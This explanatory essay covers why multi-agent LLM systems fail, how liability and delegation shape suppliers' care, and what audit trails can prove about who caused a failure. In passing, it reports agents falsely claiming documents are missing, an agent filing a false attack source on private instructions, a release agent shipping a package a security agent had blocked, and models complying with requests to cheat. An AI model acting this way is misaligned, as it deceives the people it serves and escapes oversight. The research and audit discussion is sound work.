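Many studies sort these failures with the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They found 14 kinds of failure in more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026). The smallest of the taxonomy's three categories has a 23.5% share, calculated from the shares that the essay *multi agent systems fail like organizations* gives for the other two.

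| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores part of its task, repeats steps or does not recognise when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or does not ask for clarification |
| Task verification | 23.5% | An agent stops too early, or approves a wrong result |

An earlier version of the taxonomy put the shares at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, and recent work such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those numbers. Both sets of figures are shares of the failures the researchers found, so they do not measure how often a system fails. One accident can also belong to several categories. In the pharmacy, a request with no field for frequency is a design failure, vendor B's guess is a failure to ask for clarification, and the pharmacist's approval is a failure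 of verification.

Cemri and colleagues used models that are now old, such as the GPT-4 series and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 2026 studies have mostly applied or extended MAST without repeating its full count on current models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports exactly the same share for inter-agent misalignment as MAST, to the decimal, so its list of shares is not independent evidence. Its comparison of failed and successful runs is more useful. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents had wrongly approved a result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, and the gaps were about as wide for two other models. Part of this difference is inevitable, because a run that ends in a wrong answer usually includes an agent accepting one.

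Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, reanalysed 851 of the MAST traces and found that failures vary with how the agents are connected. In layered systems, where work moves from one stage to the next, facts from early stages tended to disappear before they reached later ones. In centralised systems, the orchestrator's checks tended to drift away from what the other agents were doing. Liu and colleagues saw similar associations in 408 runs that all used the same framework, which suggests that differences between frameworks are not the only cause. The pharmacy's vendors form a layered system, so a missing word is the kind of failure one would expect.

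Whether a mistake ruins the result depends largely on whether the agents correct it. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which several agents discuss a question over multiple rounds. Of 500 debates that reached the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones. Agents failed to correct an error in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but giving agents access to evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Unlike the agents in a debate, vendor A has no chance to object once it has delivered its text.

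### When division makes long tasks reliable

Researchers disagree about whether teams of agents are worth building. Anchan and Sen attribute much of the dispute to the two sides' different assumptions. Sceptics such as Tran and Kiela argue that, because a summary cannot contain more information about a task than the record it summarises, an agent that can use the whole record should do at least as well as agents working from summaries. Supporters of dividing work point to long tasks where no single agent can use the whole record.

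Both results can appear in one study. Jwalapuram and colleagues, as reported by Anchan and Sen, found that six automated multi-agent frameworks usually did worse than asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. But on a task that buried investors' transactions in long tables of prices, a division of labour designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. The same design barely helped the older GPT-4o, which went from 22.1 to 22.6. Dividing the work means that no agent has to handle the whole long record, but this doesn't help an agent that fails even on short ones.

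Many comparisons are also unfair because the team gets more tool calls or more text to read than the single agent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to avoid this by giving five arrangements the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the same information about 100 prediction-market questions. No difference between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with 100 questions the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

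*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a striking success in dividing work among agents. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate agent, along with the strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk. For each move, they asked a small model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. The system finished the puzzle without an error.

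Voting explains how this is possible. Suppose an agent is wrong once in 1,000 attempts, and always gives the same wrong answer when it is. Without voting, a million moves would contain about 1,000 errors. If an answer must get three votes ahead to win, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the wrong answer wins is about one in a billion per move. The handoffs also have to be almost perfect, and Anchan and Sen calculate that h must be around one in a million or smaller over a million steps. Meyerson and colleagues came close to this by passing on the complete state of the puzzle instead of a summary.

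Few business jobs suit this method as well as the puzzle does. The puzzle has a known strategy, each move has one right answer that a program can compare exactly, and a short line of text gives the next agent everything it needs. A translated label can have several acceptable wordings, so the votes would need a looser comparison. Voting also cannot restore information missing from the input. If vendor B ran its agent a hundred times on "one tablet", most runs might well agree on "daily". The pharmacy could more easily copy another part of the method and pass on the full prescription at every step.

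### When the checker shares the same model

The calculation for voting assumes that attempts fail independently, but copies of the same model often fail on the same inputs. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with a model that fails 5.5% of the time and whose failures have a correlation of 0.12. If the failures were independent, a large enough vote would reduce the error rate to almost zero. With the correlation, it stops falling at about 0.7% under one simple assumption about the shared failures, and could stop as high as 3.1% under others.

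The same problem weakens checking. Suppose a checking agent catches 90% of mistakes when its failures are independent of the first agent's. If a third of the mistakes have a cause that both agents share, and the checker misses all of those, it catches only 60% overall. If all three vendors used the same model, the pharmacy might hire the third to check the labels and wrongly believe that the check was independent.

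Using different models solves only part of the problem. Pitre and colleagues found that single-model teams failed to correct their errors more often than mixed teams, perhaps because of shared blind spots, but had fewer communication failures. On a web-research benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams under an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. A weaker checker may miss more errors than a stronger one, even if its blind spots differ from those of the model it checks.

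### When the agents have different owners

In nearly all of these experiments, the agents had one owner, who could read every message and change every instruction. Shekkizhar and colleagues instead had each agent act for a separate person or organisation, with its own private documents, tools and instructions. They recorded more than 2,500 runs of legal, commercial, security and other tasks, with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

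The agents were poor at finding out what the others had. They usually contacted another agent only if the task stated which one held the missing document, even though they had a directory of agents. Some reported that a document had not been provided when an agent they had never contacted was holding it. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent's false report that it had no access could stop the rest of the team from trying again.

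Noticing a problem was often not enough to prevent a bad outcome. A shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim of an 18-day wait contradicted a warehouse list showing units in stock, but it still abandoned the purchase. In a simulated software release, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it because the security agent's decision was not binding. In another test, an agent with private instructions to cover up the source of an attack filed a false source even after receiving proof of the true one.

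When agents have different owners, it is also harder to tell why information is missing. Within one firm, a missing fact is usually a mistake. But a seller's agent is doing its job when it withholds the seller's lowest price, and the buyer's agent cannot tell from the messages alone whether an omission is an error or a tactic. Finding the faulty step afterwards is also harder, because each owner holds only part of the record. Passing on everything, which worked for the puzzle, may not be possible if one firm has to protect a patient's privacy or a client's confidential documents.

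These experiments show which failures can occur between agents with different owners, but not how much separate ownership adds to them. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on agents to label the runs and make no claims about how common each failure is. In the one family of tasks where they compared a central orchestrator with agents that worked across boundaries, neither arrangement was consistently better.

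Other agents' claims were checked only where the system enforced it, for example with a program that compared two results and rejected a mismatch. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed rules of this kind at every handoff, including one that rejects an output with a required field missing. Such a rule would have stopped a prescription with no frequency before it reached vendor B, but not a prescription with the wrong frequency.

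## Why firms may split work more than is good for others

A rule that rejects any prescription that omits the dosing frequency costs money to write, test and run. Whether vendor A pays for one depends on how much of the patient's loss it expects to bear. The pharmacy's decision to divide the work likewise depends on how much of that loss the pharmacy expects to bear. If the pharmacy keeps the savings from an extra supplier while the patient bears part of the extra risk, the pharmacy has a reason to keep adding suppliers after the total added risk outweighs the savings, even if everyone acts in good faith.

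### Harm that the firm does not pay for

Economists call harm that a deal does to people outside it an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies. A wrong order affects the vendor, its rivals and, if the item is safety-critical, the workers who rely on it. None of them had a say in giving the job to an agent. The agent might place forty such orders before anyone checks them.

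An invented example shows how this can lead to too many handoffs. Suppose that dividing a job with n handoffs brings a firm a benefit of 10n − n²/2, in thousands of dollars a year. Each handoff costs the firm 2 to arrange and costs outsiders 4 in expected harm. Another handoff adds about 10 − n to the benefit, which exceeds the full cost of 6 until there are 4 handoffs, so 4 is the best number. But a firm that pays for only a quarter of the outside harm has a cost of 2 + 1 = 3 per handoff, so it chooses 7.

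| Cost of arranging a handoff | Best number of handoffs | Number the firm chooses | Firm's gain | Harm left with outsiders | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 24.5 | 21 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 40.5 | 27 | 13.5 |

When arranging a handoff becomes free, the best number of handoffs and the number the firm chooses both rise by two. The gap between them stays at three because it comes from the harm the firm does not pay for, which has not changed. Cheaper contracting is still an improvement overall in this example, but the firm gains 16 while outsiders lose 6.

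Hoshino's *The Price of Over-Delegation*, a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proves a more general result. In the model, a regulator sets the share of handoff costs that developers must bear, and the developers then decide where to divide a sequence of tasks. Whenever their share is below 100%, they divide the work more than is best for society. The formula for the resulting loss does not include the size of the workflow or the productivity of the agents, so better agents alone would not solve the problem. Enforcing liability also costs money, which the regulator has to weigh against the benefit. If the regulator sets the share that best balances the two, the remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost would cut the loss to a quarter.

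The theorem assumes that handoffs harm others, but they don't always. In the bookkeeping test by Anchan and Sen, dividing a long ledger among fresh agents made the final balance more accurate. If outsiders relied on that balance, extra handoffs would reduce the harm to them, and a firm that ignored their interests would divide the work too little. Hoshino's result is more relevant to short jobs, such as translating one label, where handoffs are more likely to do harm.

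The share of the harm that a firm pays for may also depend on how it divides the work. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, liability works only if someone can trace the harm to an actor. If every handoff makes tracing harder, splitting the work lowers the share the firm expects to pay. In the first row of the table, a firm would choose 6 handoffs if it expected to pay for half of the outside harm, and 8 if it expected to pay for none.

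### Why sharing a loss weakens the incentive to take care

Even if the firms in a chain together pay for all the harm, each may still be too careless. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analysed people who produce something together and share the proceeds. Border's lecture notes on the model, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, list the two conditions that cause this problem. Only the team's total output is visible, so pay cannot depend on what each member did, and the payments to members must add up to exactly that output.

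The same reasoning applies to losses. Suppose vendor A, vendor B and the pharmacy agree to split any damages equally. Vendor A could run a check that costs $2,000 a year and prevents $5,000 a year in expected damages. The check is worth its cost, but vendor A would save only a third of the $5,000, about $1,667, so it skips the check. With ten firms in the chain, it would save only $500. An unequal split would not solve this, because a larger share for one firm means a smaller one for another. All three firms would have the full incentive only if each had to pay the full damages, and together they would then pay three times the damages.

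Holmstrom concluded that someone has to run an incentive scheme in which the team's pay does not always add up to the value of what it produces. For example, an outside owner could keep everyone's pay when the result falls short. This gives a firm with a separate owner an advantage over a partnership, and it is a reason to expect some chains of small suppliers to lose out to a single company. But Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) argue in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* that companies seldom use such schemes, and mostly supervise the work instead, because whoever keeps the money profits when the team fails and so may be tempted to make it fail.

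The problem is easier to solve if someone can establish where a mistake began. *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (2024) considers a failure that starts at one firm and spreads to the firms after it. In this model, payments can add up to exactly the total loss and still give every firm the right incentive. The firm where the failure starts pays for its own loss and for the losses it could expect to cause further along if later firms were careful. The later firms pay the rest. Later firms also invest more in care when earlier ones do. For example, if vendor A often drops words, vendor B gets less benefit from translating carefully.

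### Suppliers with little to lose

Some suppliers could not pay for a serious accident even if a court held them fully responsible. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such suppliers tend to take on too much risky work and do it with too little care. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so liability beyond its assets has no further effect on its decisions.

Suppose vendor A has $50,000 in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but vendor A expects to pay only $500, which is 1% of its assets. It would therefore reject a $2,000 precaution, even one that would eliminate the risk. It would also accept the work for any profit above $500.

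This makes outside suppliers look cheaper than they are. A pharmacy with several million dollars in assets would have to count the full $10,000 if it did the work itself, while vendor A can leave $9,500 of it out of its price. The pharmacy would take that $9,500 into account only if the law also made it liable for harm its vendors cause.

Vendor A also has little reason to insure itself. A fair premium for full cover would be $10,000 a year, and 95% of it would pay for losses that the vendor would not otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, firms that dislike risk buy full cover if their assets exceed a certain level and otherwise buy none.

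How many assets a supplier needs before it takes care depends partly on the liability rule. A firm pays for any harm it causes under strict liability, but only for harm caused by taking too little care under negligence. Suppose the $2,000 precaution halves the risk and a court would consider it sufficient care. Under strict liability, it lowers the chance of paying from 1% to 0.5%, so it makes sense only for a supplier with more than $400,000 to lose. Under negligence, it removes the chance of paying altogether, so it makes sense for a supplier with more than $200,000 to lose. But negligence does not always lead to more care. Shavell's model treats care as effort that leaves a firm's assets untouched, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care if the firm has to spend money on precautions.

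Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for evidence that large companies push dangerous work out to small ones for this reason. They studied hazards that cause disease many years after a worker's exposure. The damages are large, and the delay gives a company time to separate the dangerous work from its assets. Using data on small firms that entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked the changes in liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries. In a research grant proposal, the economist Rausser describes how a company can separate dangerous work from its assets, either by moving the hazardous process into a subsidiary or by buying the product from an outside supplier that fully expects to go bankrupt if there is an accident.

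The number of new small firms is indirect evidence, because it does not show where those firms got their work or why anyone founded them. American regulation of workplace safety and pollution also changed in the early 1970s, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of liability. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared pollution releases across states with different liability laws. It found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of releases, after allowing for the possibility that pollution had influenced which laws states adopted. The effect varied with firm size. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they had less to lose, but their number had not necessarily grown.

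The comparison with AI vendors is imperfect. A wrong dose usually causes harm much sooner than a toxic chemical does, so a vendor has less time to close down or move its assets. But a vendor that rents its model and servers may never have had many assets.

### Delegation as a way to avoid blame

A firm may also benefit from delegating because people then blame it less. The McShane Group, a consultancy, advertised temporary executives who could make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the new permanent leaders would not inherit the resentment. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) cites this advertisement as an example of delegating to avoid blame, a motive it tested on students in Zurich.

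The students played in groups of four, with 20 points to divide. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to A and B and 1 point each to the two receivers. In some versions A could instead leave the choice to B, who could not refuse it. A randomly selected receiver could then spend one point to take up to seven points from the other players. In a separate version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die that chose the unfair split 40% of the time.

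| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated and the die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating was also the most profitable choice for A, with expected earnings of 5.93 points against 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. Players seem to have understood this, since 17% of A players delegated when receivers could not punish anyone and 56% did when they could. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

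Delegation did not clearly leave the receivers worse off. When they could punish, the unfair split occurred in 38% of groups without the option to delegate and 39% of groups with it, because many B players chose to be fair. Delegation mainly changed who took the blame. Receivers blamed A more for relying on a die than for relying on a person, perhaps because they could not sensibly punish a die. A pharmacy that runs its own AI agent may therefore keep more of the blame than one that hires a vendor, because customers can complain about a vendor by name.

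Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011) describes an experiment in which one player could either split $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to do so to a third. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings. Keeping all $10 directly cost the first player an average of $5.22 in punishment. Selling the right for $10 cost $4.30, even though the buyer had no real choice but to keep the whole $10 to recover the price, and the poorer player again got nothing. The difference disappeared for less selfish choices. Keeping $7 directly cost $2.03, and selling for $7 to a buyer who kept only that amount cost $2.02. In a variant described in the paper's appendix, the first player could let the third player take the money, and this did not significantly reduce the punishment.

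Markets can deflect blame in a similar way. In *Competitive Pricing Reduces Wasteful Counterproductive Behaviors* (Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder, 2017), a powerful buyer traded with one of two sellers. Sellers punished a low price significantly less when it came from an auction than when the buyer dictated it. This can be useful because retaliation wastes money on both sides. But an agent can hold an auction for every small job, and then no one may seem to have chosen a price that leaves no money for checking.

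In the experiments in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired someone else to decide. Recipients got significantly less when a hired agent decided, and in many cases close to nothing. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, the participants tended to choose the agents who gave away least, so they could get a selfish result without asking for one. Similarly, a buyer who always picks the cheapest vendor could get a careless one without asking for carelessness.

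This finding seems to depend on the set-up. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), people could choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Selfish people may prefer to decide for themselves. Delegation can also hurt outsiders even when the person delegating wants to treat them well. In an experiment by Szymczak (2026), principals set targets that respected a third party's interests, but their agents on average took money from that party.

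### Dishonesty when the agent is a machine

These hired agents were all people, but *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested delegation to AI. Participants privately saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers. Two studies, with 597 and 801 people, gave nearly the same results. In the second, participants could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for delegation cover only those who did.

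| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told a machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose the data for training a machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute this pattern to people's moral reluctance to give an explicitly dishonest order. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie. Similarly, a manager who asks an agent for the cheapest possible labels never has to tell it to skip checks.

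People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language, however, and the effect was weaker in that case. When participants wrote instructions, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, roughly as many as when they had to specify a rule for each number. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people to. Machines and people differed more in how often they complied. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%, while people often refused even though they would have earned more by complying. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating more than any other safeguard in the study, but usually did not eliminate it.

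These models are now old, and their successors may refuse more often. But in a chain of human subcontractors, several people might object to a dishonest or reckless instruction, and replacing them with software removes those chances unless developers build it to refuse. By contrast, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that, in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, people acted more for the common good when they delegated to artificial agents.

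These are all games with small stakes, played mostly among strangers. They make it plausible that a manager would prefer some distance from a decision, but they do not measure how often companies hire suppliers for that reason.

### What can keep suppliers careful

Suppliers can also be more careful than their customers. Suppose a set of tests for label translation costs $20,000 a year to maintain and prevents $200 of expected harm at each pharmacy. No single pharmacy would pay for it, but a vendor with 500 pharmacies as customers could use it to prevent $100,000 of expected harm. Giving the work to that vendor would make patients safer, provided the vendor has a reason to spend the money, such as liability for the harm or customers who will pay more for a safer service.

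A good reputation can give a supplier with few assets a reason to take precautions. In the example of the precaution that halves a 1% risk, a supplier under strict liability would spend the $2,000 only if it had at least $400,000 to lose. Vendor A has only $50,000 in assets, but the precaution is still worth buying if it also expects future profits worth more than $350,000 and an accident would drive its customers away. Cheap contracting can weaken this incentive if a buyer picks a new supplier for every job, or strengthen it if thousands of buyers can quickly learn about one failure.

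This works only if customers hear about the failure. *On Modes of Economic Governance* (Dixit, 2001) models traders from two large populations who have too little information about cheating to sustain cooperation by themselves. In the model, a private intermediary can supply the missing information and enforcement for a profit. An online marketplace that records complaints about vendors could be such an intermediary.

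Records of past failures are much less useful when accidents are rare. A supplier with a 1% yearly risk has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, and one that has halved the risk has a 95% chance. A buyer who compares their records will usually see no difference. The buyer can instead inspect how each supplier works, but that costs money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that the cost of rigorous monitoring for high-stakes tasks may make a person cheaper than an AI agent. That cost would discourage harmful splitting, as long as buyers don't skip the monitoring.

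Contracts can help even when nobody can enforce them. In Szymczak's experiment, the agreed terms influenced how much effort agents put in and how they treated the third party, although the principals could not compel them.

A solvent buyer can also refuse to hire a supplier without liability insurance. If vendor A has to buy full cover, a fair premium is $10,000 a year without the precaution and $5,000 with it. Vendor A would then spend $2,000 on the precaution to save $5,000 in premiums. It would also have to include the premium in its price, so its service would no longer look cheaper than it was. A minimum asset requirement is cruder because, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, it can exclude suppliers from work they should be free to do. Vendor A might be able to pay $10,000 every year for the harm it is expected to cause, but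 it could never show that it had $1 million.

Insurance improves care only if the insurer can observe the precautions and adjust the premium. If it cannot, vendor A pays the same $10,000 whether or not it buys the check, so it has no reason to buy it. Vendor A may even become more careless, because its own $50,000 is no longer at risk. An insurer can test whether a vendor's software rejects a prescription with a missing field, but it would have more trouble judging how the next version of the vendor's model will handle a wrong dose.

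## Records, and what they can prove about who caused a failure

Liability and insurance make a supplier more careful only if someone can find out afterwards that it made the mistake. The main evidence is the trace, the stored record of what each agent received, did and passed on. A complete trace of the pharmacy's label would show "weekly" on the prescription but not in the line from vendor A. But each firm usually holds only its own part of the trace, and even experts who can read every part often disagree about which step was the decisive mistake, so records establish what happened more often than who should answer for it.

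### What a trace has to contain

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a collection of traces for studying how agents fail. Each trace contains the task, the design of the system, and every agent's prompts and tools. For each step, it also includes the name of the agent that acted, everything it received, what it produced, and a raw log of any tools it used. This is enough for a developer debugging its own system, but when several firms share the work, an investigator also needs to know who owned each agent and what that agent was allowed to do.

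| What the trace records | What it could settle in the pharmacy case |
|---|---|
| Agent's identity and owner | Which firm's agent wrote "one tablet" |
| Instructions and context received | Whether vendor A had the whole prescription, and whether the pharmacy's request had a field for frequency |
| Authority given | Whether vendor B could fill in a missing direction or had to ask |
| Tools called, with inputs and results | Whether vendor A's text-recognition software missed "weekly" or the agent dropped it later |
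| Output | What each vendor delivered |
| Time | How long the pharmacist spent on the batch before approving it |
| Model version | Whether the developer has changed the model since the accident |

One missing field can make a long record useless for a particular question. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rules that a program can check. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant steps recorded, nobody can tell from the record whether the system obeyed the rule. Suppose the pharmacy requires a person to approve every label but its software does not log approvals. An auditor would then have to answer "undecidable" rather than conclude that nobody approved the label.

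The record also has to include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval for the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent corrected a problem or evaded the check.

### How to measure whether a record is good enough

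Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five parts and propose measures for each.

| Part | Question for the auditor | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary details that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases on record, such as retries, approvals and handoffs; amount missing |
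| Policy checkability | Did the system follow the rules? | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay between a violation and its discovery |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Level of protection against tampering; time needed to verify it |

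A system counts as auditable only if it reaches a minimum level in all five parts, so a system whose log anybody can edit does not qualify, however detailed the log is. The minimum levels depend on the deployment, and a firm that sets its own could set them low.

Records can have four levels of protection against tampering. At level 0, someone can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, the software only allows new entries, so nobody can delete or reorder old ones. At level 2, each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry, so changing one entry breaks the links that follow. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider, such as an auditor, verify the log without trusting the firm that kept it, though an auditor's independence depends partly on who pays. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed protected their records in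 any of these ways.

Even a signature proves only that nobody has altered an entry since an agent or firm signed it. In tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues, an agent filed a false report, and signing it would not have shown that the report was false.

Good records are rare, but the delay they add does not explain why. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and stores a signed record of the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis met the requirements for four of the five parts. It fell short on responsibility because it recorded which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

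### Linking the records of different firms

To combine their records, firms need a common reference, such as an identifier that stays with the job like a parcel's tracking number. A2A's task numbers do not do this, because the pharmacy's agent opens separate tasks with vendors A and B, and only the pharmacy's records connect them. If vendor A's agent passes the prescription on to a fourth firm, it opens another task that the pharmacy may never hear about.

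A shared identifier shows that two records belong to the same job, but not that anyone authorised the work. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes how authority gets lost. A person clicks "Allow", and an application receives a token, a digital pass to certain data. When the application's agent hands part of the job to another agent, it may share the same token, which often gives the second agent more access than it needs. If it doesn't, the second agent works without a token, and the logs show one service calling another, but an investigator cannot trace the call back to a person's decision.

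Signed delegation credentials are meant to fill this gap. Each time an agent delegates, it adds a signed statement that names the next agent, narrows its permissions and states the purpose. The pharmacy could let vendor A read one prescription to extract the directions, but forbid it to share the text. After an accident, the chain of signatures would be evidence of who authorised whom. The essay's author is developing a protocol for this, the Agent Identity Protocol, and acknowledges that no such approach is in mainstream use yet.

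These credentials can show that an agent had permission to act, but not what it did. Nian and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier proposal for delegation tokens, which covers only the moment of authorisation. A valid credential could prove that vendor B had permission to translate the label, but it would not explain where the word "daily" came from.

### Where the chain of records breaks

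Even a firm willing to keep records may not know what to record, or which suppliers it could ask for explanations, because it can see only a little way along the chain. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of its view the "accountability horizon".

The horizon also limits what an injured person can find out. The European Union's highest court has held that people have a right to know who received their personal data. But Cobbe and colleagues point out that a firm that does not know the recipients' identities may give only their categories. A patient might learn that the prescription went to "software providers", which is little help in finding vendor A. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it moves between firms, and requiring AI providers to check who their customers are, as banks do. They warn that customer checks would let providers see only a step or two further along the chain.

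Different owners also keep records for different periods. Suppose vendor A deletes its logs after 30 days, the pharmacy keeps its own for two years, and the patient's injury is discovered after three months. The pharmacy can still show what vendor A delivered, but nobody can find out why "weekly" was missing. Vendor A may also refuse to disclose its prompts and its agent's design, because these trade secrets are much of what it sells.

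Privacy law can require a vendor to remove information that an investigator could later need. A prescription, for example, is sensitive health data, and a vendor may have to delete or redact it once the job is over. A hash partly solves this problem. Vendor A could delete the prescription but keep its hash, which an investigator could later use to check whether the pharmacy's copy matches what vendor A received.

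Small risks of losing a record add up in a long chain. If each of ten links keeps a usable record 95% of the time, and losses are independent, all ten records survive with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising each link to 99% brings this to about 90%, and a 95% chance of keeping all ten requires about 99.5% from every link. But losses may not be independent. If all ten firms stored their logs with the same cloud provider and lost them only when it failed, which happened 5% of the time, all ten records would survive 95% of the time.

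An incomplete chain of records can still be enough to show where a failure began. The pharmacy holds the prescription, vendor A's text and vendor B's label, so even without either vendor's logs it can see where "weekly" disappeared and where "daily" appeared. It has all three because all the work passed back through its own agent. If vendor A had sent its text straight to vendor B, the pharmacy would have only the prescription and the finished label. Firms may have a reason to keep poor records if being hard to trace lowers what they expect to pay. This is one argument for court-ordered disclosure and for presumptions against a firm that cannot produce its records.

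Nian and colleagues also report a method for identifying which agent wrote which text when the logs are gone. It hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes, which someone with the right keys can look for later. In tests with four to six agents, the method matched 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, it identified the right agent 22% to 24% of the time, compared with about 4% at most for the alternatives. Each firm would have to install the signal in advance, and the method cannot show whether anyone broke a rule.

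### How much the missing parts matter

Failure attribution means working out from the record of a run which agent and which step caused a failure. Chen and colleagues used TraceElephant to measure how much attribution depends on the quality of that record. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems, two with teams of agents and one with a single coding agent. Experts labelled the component and the step at fault in each run, and an AI investigator then tried to reach the same answers from different parts of the record.

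| What the investigator had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace, and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| No metadata (the system's design and the agents' prompts and tools) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs (what each agent received) | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The loss is greatest for the exact step, because an investigator who cannot see what an agent received cannot tell whether it made the mistake or inherited it. The investigator in these tests also knew the correct answer to the failed task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full trace fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. Chen and colleagues used models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Newer models would probably score higher, but they would still have no access to inputs that nobody recorded.

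Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs with the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. They regard this as a limitation of the benchmark, since developers can normally see more of their own systems.

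An outsider often cannot get the full record, because A2A hides the inner workings of a supplier's agent from the supplier's customers. The pharmacy at least knows what it sent to each vendor, so its record falls somewhere between the full and the output-only record. A patient who wants to make a claim may have only the label and a memory of what the doctor said. The output-only results could therefore be too optimistic for a claimant, because they assume the investigator can read every agent's output.

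### When experts read the same record differently

Better records would not remove all disagreement. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to read 289 logs and mark every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56.1% were marked by only one, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three. Disagreement between experts over whether a step was at fault reached about 60%.

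One reason is that experts disagree about how an agent should have done the job. In an example from the study, one analyst expects an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code, so they will find the first mistake in different places.

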